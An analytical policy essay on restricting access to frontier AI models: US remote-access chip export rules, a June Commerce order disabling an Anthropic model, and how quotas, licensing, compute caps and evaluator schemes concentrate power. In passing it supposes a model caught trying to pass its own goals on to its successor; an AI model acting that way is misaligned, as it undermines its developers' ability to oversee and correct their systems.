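As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 750 H100s, counted across sites that work together as one.

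Suppliers have to ask who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't give enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the owner starts renting them to a restricted customer. Data centres that were already serving such customers need a licence by February 17, 2027 to continue.

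At 40% efficiency, 750 H100s would take over a century to perform 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is a serious barrier to the largest training runs. The same chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about four months. If the computing needed to match a given model fell threefold each year, then after two years the 750 chips could train a model of V3's ability in two weeks.

The rule faces the same legal doubt as the June order against Anthropic, because Commerce had long advised that remote use was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that Commerce had supported the bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

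Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. An unnamed source told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The source thought Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

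That is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot is already looking for chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. If its releases did come twice as far apart, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. This would add about three months to its average lag, or more if each new model was also weaker than it would otherwise have been.

Besides the rule, American companies' better defences against distillation have reportedly caused delays. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one source blamed this partly on those defences. The Business Times reports that they have slowed Moonshot too, although Moonshot has responded by copying from Google's and Meta's models instead.

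Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term. But in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), he says the rule could also make Chinese developers less vulnerable to later restrictions by pushing them towards domestic chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, the United States will have lost much of its power to impose such a limit again.

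### What to do with the delay

Even if limits only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, supporters can argue that the delay is worth having, since a few months' warning could prevent a great deal of harm. But if people are no better prepared when the delay ends, the limit will have postponed the harm with little benefit to justify its drawbacks.

Barnett wants governments to use the time to find out where AI chips are, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries and develop reliable ways to monitor data centres. Barnett also wants them to make developers report what their models can do, and to start building enough trust with China for mutual inspections. Barnett says governments should start early because nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return in advance. These steps are a small burden compared with a ban on training, and without them a later government might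 be unable to impose one.

But such measures mainly make it possible to extend the limit. They would not help a hospital if attackers obtained a powerful model anyway. Governments would also have to use the time the limit provides for the resilience measures that Kapoor and Narayanan propose, such as security testing for hospitals and screening of DNA orders. Finding 10,000 software flaws protects nobody until hospitals and power companies have installed the fixes. If the fear is losing control of AI itself, researchers have to use the delay to find ways to control more capable systems, which is much less predictable than patching software.

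Gundlach and colleagues call the period when only a few organisations have the strongest models a "governance window", in which those organisations can learn to handle the models safely. They also warn that small groups can use the same period to accumulate power and influence.

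## Which kind of limit puts the most power in the fewest hands

The kind of limit partly determines how much power those small groups gain. A provider's quota, a cabinet secretary's letter and a cap written into law could all keep the same model from the same customer, but each puts different people in charge. The table compares five arrangements. "Open access" here means that the law doesn't restrict who may use a model once its developer has released it.

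| Arrangement | Who decides | Published criterion | Who can appeal | Whom the decider can single out | Who has the strongest models meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company quotas | The provider | Yes for token limits; only in outline for choosing partners | Customers, under their contracts | Any customer | The provider and its chosen partners |
| Case-by-case government approval | A few officials | None, or a classified one | The developer and its customers, with difficulty | Any company, or all foreigners | The developer, the government and approved partners |
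| Licensing under statute | An agency, within limits set by legislators | Yes, but applying it takes judgement | The developer, in court | A company, if officials bend their judgement | The developer, unless the law covers internal use |
| Fixed compute cap | Legislators, then auditors | A number | The developer, mainly over the count | Nobody openly, though exemptions can favour someone | Companies already at the cap |
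| Open access | Each developer, when it chooses what to release | None | Nobody | Any customer, unless the model is open-weight | The developers with the most compute |

Case-by-case government approval concentrates power the most. One official can act against one company without a published test, and the people affected have few ways to object. A company that picks its own customers has almost as much discretion, but a rejected customer can usually try a competitor, which isn't an option when the Commerce Department refuses approval.

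### When a company decides

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 shows how much discretion a provider can have. When a request set off one of the model's safeguards, a weaker model answered it. Anthropic told users about the switch if the subject was hacking or biology, but not if the safeguard flagged the request as possible distillation, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). AI researchers objected, and within two days of the launch Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too.

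People can't appeal against a limit they don't know about. Public complaint worked quickly here, but only because the affected users included researchers Anthropic had reason to listen to. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". He objects above all to companies assuming that such decisions are theirs to make.

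*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports complaints from security researchers that they do not understand what kind of access companies have given them or how much freedom they have to test a model. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what someone excluded from a tier can do about it, though it does not object to tiers as such.

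### The June directive as a test

The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does badly on almost every question in the table. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Transformer does not oppose licensing, and it argues that private companies should not decide what risks society bears, but it says the administration created the worst version of a licensing system.

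Without a criterion, it was also unclear what Anthropic had to do. David Sacks's account suggested that fixing the jailbreak would have been enough. But an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which Anthropic could not do for it.

The United States and Britain both tested Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The Commerce Department still had it disabled within a day of a complaint from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings to the Treasury secretary. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, argues that people who fear industry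 capture of a future regulator should fear this arrangement more, because the outcome depended on which executive could reach which cabinet secretary.

It is harder to tell whether Commerce singled Anthropic out. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking ability, and notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that Commerce could have ended the speculation by stating publicly what the threat was, what steps would remove it and how likely other models were to have the same problem. However, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 less than two weeks later, so officials were evidently worried about more than one company, although they made a request of OpenAI rather than issuing an order as they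 had with Anthropic.

RUSI makes a broader criticism, describing the June executive order as part of "securitisation", the security studies term for treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small circle may handle it outside ordinary politics. On this account, the question of who may use AI has moved from open debate, where people expect disclosure and oversight, into national security. The order and the EU's AI Act both give the state access, but RUSI contrasts the order's classified threshold with Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, which set out publicly when officials may demand documents or evaluate a model.

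Secrecy also weakens companies when they bargain with officials. RUSI notes that without a common standard, each company negotiates alone, and early cooperation can earn it government contracts. A company already in dispute with the Pentagon is poorly placed to refuse a "voluntary" request.

### People outside the United States

Foreign customers had the least say in the decision. They could not vote for the officials who made it, and the directive applied to them because of their nationality, regardless of how they used the model. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit later in June, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive.

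In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, warns against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or any other ally. He thinks it may have reflected a real security concern, or a mistaken or excessive response to one. He seems right about the motive, since the order treated every foreign country alike, but a hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable 5 still lost access to it.

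Other governments are already trying to depend less on American models. RUSI lists a European package on technological sovereignty, a British consortium that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These projects spread control more widely, though some replace dependence on Washington with dependence on what Chinese companies choose to publish next.

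An American licensing statute would give foreigners rules they could read and plan around, but still no vote. Rasser also wants allied governments to recognise one another's security evaluations, starting with the ten governments in an existing network on AI measurement. A treaty could go further, but MIRI's draft would put the United States and China in charge, so most countries would still follow rules that those two had largely written.

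### Fixed numbers and judgements of risk

The AI Futures Project argues for a uniform rule about compute if the government might be malicious or incompetent. Its rule would require every company to reserve at least 70% of its compute for outside customers, so an official who wants to hurt one company could not raise that company's minimum to 90% without raising everyone's. A company could still bribe an inspector to overlook a breach, but the breach would be fairly easy to prove later, because the company either met the 70% minimum or did not.

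Under a risk limit of 1% a month, a biased assessor can rate a disfavoured company's risk at 1.5% and a favoured one's at 0.5%. No one can prove the assessor was dishonest, because the true figures are unknown.

Limits based on judgements of risk nevertheless fit the danger much better than limits on compute. If a company catches its model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, it should stop using that model until somebody understands the problem. A compute rule would let the company carry on as long as its shares of compute met the rule. A risk limit would also reward a company for choosing a safer design that needed ten times as much computing, which a compute rule would not.

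Officials can use a uniform rule to punish one company by choosing a number with that company in mind, so the AI Futures Project slightly overstates its case when it says a government has no way to do this. A 70% rule would barely affect a company with millions of customers, but a rival that mostly does research would have to find buyers or leave chips idle. Even so, the rule would be public, so other companies and legislators could see the bias and object.

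The way a cap is enforced can also concentrate power. Aguirre's cap would be the same for everyone, but whoever ran the remote "governor" that lets large clusters keep computing could switch off any of them.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks domestic licensing concentrates power less than people fear. A regulator that decides whether companies may proceed does not need an AI model of its own. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers can compete under its rules. Carlsmith grants that the power to say "stop" is worrying in itself, but points out that governments already have it over many technologies.

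Licensing schemes also differ in who can block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed framework cannot block one, while Anthropic's framework lets the government do so. An evaluator without a veto has little power to abuse, but the decision then stays with the company.

Carlsmith worries much more about enforcement between countries than within them. Companies can show their secrets to a neutral regulator at home, but the United States and China would each expect an international inspector to leak its secrets to the other. They might feel pressure to merge their work into a single project, or one country might try to enforce the rules on everyone through military superiority. Policing secret research on algorithms would also require surveillance that Carlsmith finds far more frightening than counting chips. A compute cap leaves little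 room for favouritism within one country, but enforcing it worldwide could concentrate power more than anything Commerce did in June.

### Models that only insiders can use

A limit on public access does not stop a developer's staff from using the model. Even before any government intervened, companies had access to better models than their customers did. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did not plan to release for months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes such unreleased systems as both a great American advantage and an overlooked vulnerability.

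The gap is wider for people who rely on open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on its capabilities index in 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best internal model in November was another 6.9 points ahead of the best one it sold. Added together, these gaps put Anthropic's researchers about 15 points ahead of someone who can use only open models, though the sum is rough because the two scales differ.

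Some restrictions widen this gap more than others. The review in the June order lasts at most 30 days, which is short compared with the months that companies already keep some models to themselves. Open-ended restrictions widen the gap more. The public waited two months for a model of Mythos Preview's class, and got it with safeguards that did not apply to the chosen partners. A company may get further ahead during such a restriction if it can use its best model to speed up its own research while nobody else can buy it.

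Anthropic's June framework would require developers to describe internal models in their risk reports if these were substantially riskier than the ones on sale. The agency could bar a company from "deployment" of further models, but the framework does not specify whether that covers the company's own use. Amodei's November outline does let regulators block internal use.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how companies use AI internally, suggests that developers tell the government about their internal systems in return for energy and better security. This would help officials see what companies have but do little for anyone else, and it would give the state and the largest developers more reasons to protect each other.

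The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would make a developer wait nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. If a model finished training in January and went on sale in March, customers would have it for seven months before its developer could use it for that purpose. The group calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and expects it to help society prepare. The rule covers only AI research, so a company could still use an unreleased model to trade shares or plan a lobbying campaign.

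Governments can also get ahead of the public, because the June order offers them models before anyone else. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the state should have AI at least as capable as the AI the state uses against them. A tax office could then use a new model in an audit only if the taxpayer could use one as good. This principle is useful for courts and agencies, although Amodei's company would sell many of the models. The principle would not affect spying or war, where the state does not tell its target that it is acting.

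### Concentration without limits

Removing every restriction would not give everyone equal power either. The developers with the most chips would still train the strongest models, use them first and decide which ones to release. Brookings argues that today's technology giants used the open internet to grow, then stopped others from doing the same, and that they are now repeating this with AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives a more mixed account, finding lively competition among the companies that make general-purpose models but lasting risks to competition elsewhere in the industry.

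In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre doubts that open-weight models would spread power much, because open-source operating systems have existed for decades and Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market. The first step he proposes is to avoid building superintelligence, because it would give overwhelming power to whichever company or government controlled it, or to the system itself if nobody did.

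For the AI that remains, he wants to keep control of the risks fairly central while spreading the benefits:

- Governments or non-profits would develop some models, under charters that commit them to the public interest.
- AI assistants would have a legal duty to put their users' interests before their maker's, as a lawyer must for a client.
- Companies would pay the people whose data they train on.
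- A public fund would own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens.
- Access to AI tools would depend on how risky they are.

The dividends and data payments would spread money, but they wouldn't give citizens a say in what a model may do. Public development would spread control only if voters could supervise it, and Aguirre admits there are few working examples to learn from. The duty of loyalty is probably his best idea here, because it would limit what a provider can do with its position even if the market stayed concentrated. It might have ruled out the hidden switch to a weaker model in Fable 5.

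### Safeguards and the failures they address

Published criteria make it harder to single out one company. Under the equal-treatment rule that Anthropic suggests, an agency would also have to ignore anything unrelated to a model's abilities and test record. Under these rules, Commerce would have had to explain in June why it restricted Fable 5 and not GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. An agency could reasonably keep its exact test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail them. The agency could still publish what kinds of ability it tests and what score counts as dangerous.

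**Time limits** stop an emergency order from becoming permanent just because nobody reviews it. Lutnick's first letter had no end date. Rasser proposes giving an agency 72 hours to check a specific claim and issue a temporary order, then 30 days to publish a written decision backed by independent tests. If the agency missed the deadline, the order would lapse.

Commerce lifted the June controls after 18 days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened the shutdown. The 72-hour check might have shortened it, because Rasser pairs the check with responses scaled to the threat. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and extra monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency shutdown. But a short deadline is dangerous if the agency cannot do the work in time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser would build on, has about 30 staff and has had about $30 million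 in total since 2024.

**Courts** can correct retaliation and orders that exceed an official's powers. In February the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A judge suspended the label, which EFF, a digital-rights group, says would otherwise have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. In August Judge Rita Lin struck the label down as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the administration, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic wins a court ruling* (2026). The June order came from a different department, and the ruling does not prove that this order was also retaliation.

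The final ruling took six months, about as long as it takes Chinese developers to match a leading American model. Export orders are also harder to challenge. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute for suing federal agencies, and *15 C.F.R. § 756.3* lets the government show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the other side. Moloney (2025) also finds long delays and little transparency in the department's blacklist of foreign companies. Anthropic's option of making the agency go to court first could avoid the delay, since even an emergency order would expire unless a judge upheld it.

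Using several independent evaluators reduces the power of any one informant or assessor. In June, officials relied on a report from one company with interests of its own. The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several assessors and give each assessor the same weight for every company. One assessor could still abuse this system by giving an extreme estimate. If four assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.8% and a hostile fifth says 5%, the average is 1.64%, and the company breaches a 1% limit. The median, or middle estimate, would stay at 0.8%. But using the median would also mean ignoring a lone assessor who had found something the others missed, so an extreme estimate should at least prompt a review.

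**Equal limits on internal use** are the only one of these safeguards that addresses the gap between insiders and the public. If a model is too dangerous for vetted hospitals and banks, the developer's sales team should not use it either. Staff who test or repair the model would need an exemption, with a record of what they did. The August framework reportedly already includes a similar provision for models under review.

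That arrangement is voluntary, lasts up to 30 days and applies only to companies. To stop officials from gaining an advantage, the limit would also have to cover government agencies that preview a model. Inspectors like METR's could check a company's records but not the NSA's, so Congress would have to give that job to its intelligence committees or to an inspector with the necessary clearance.
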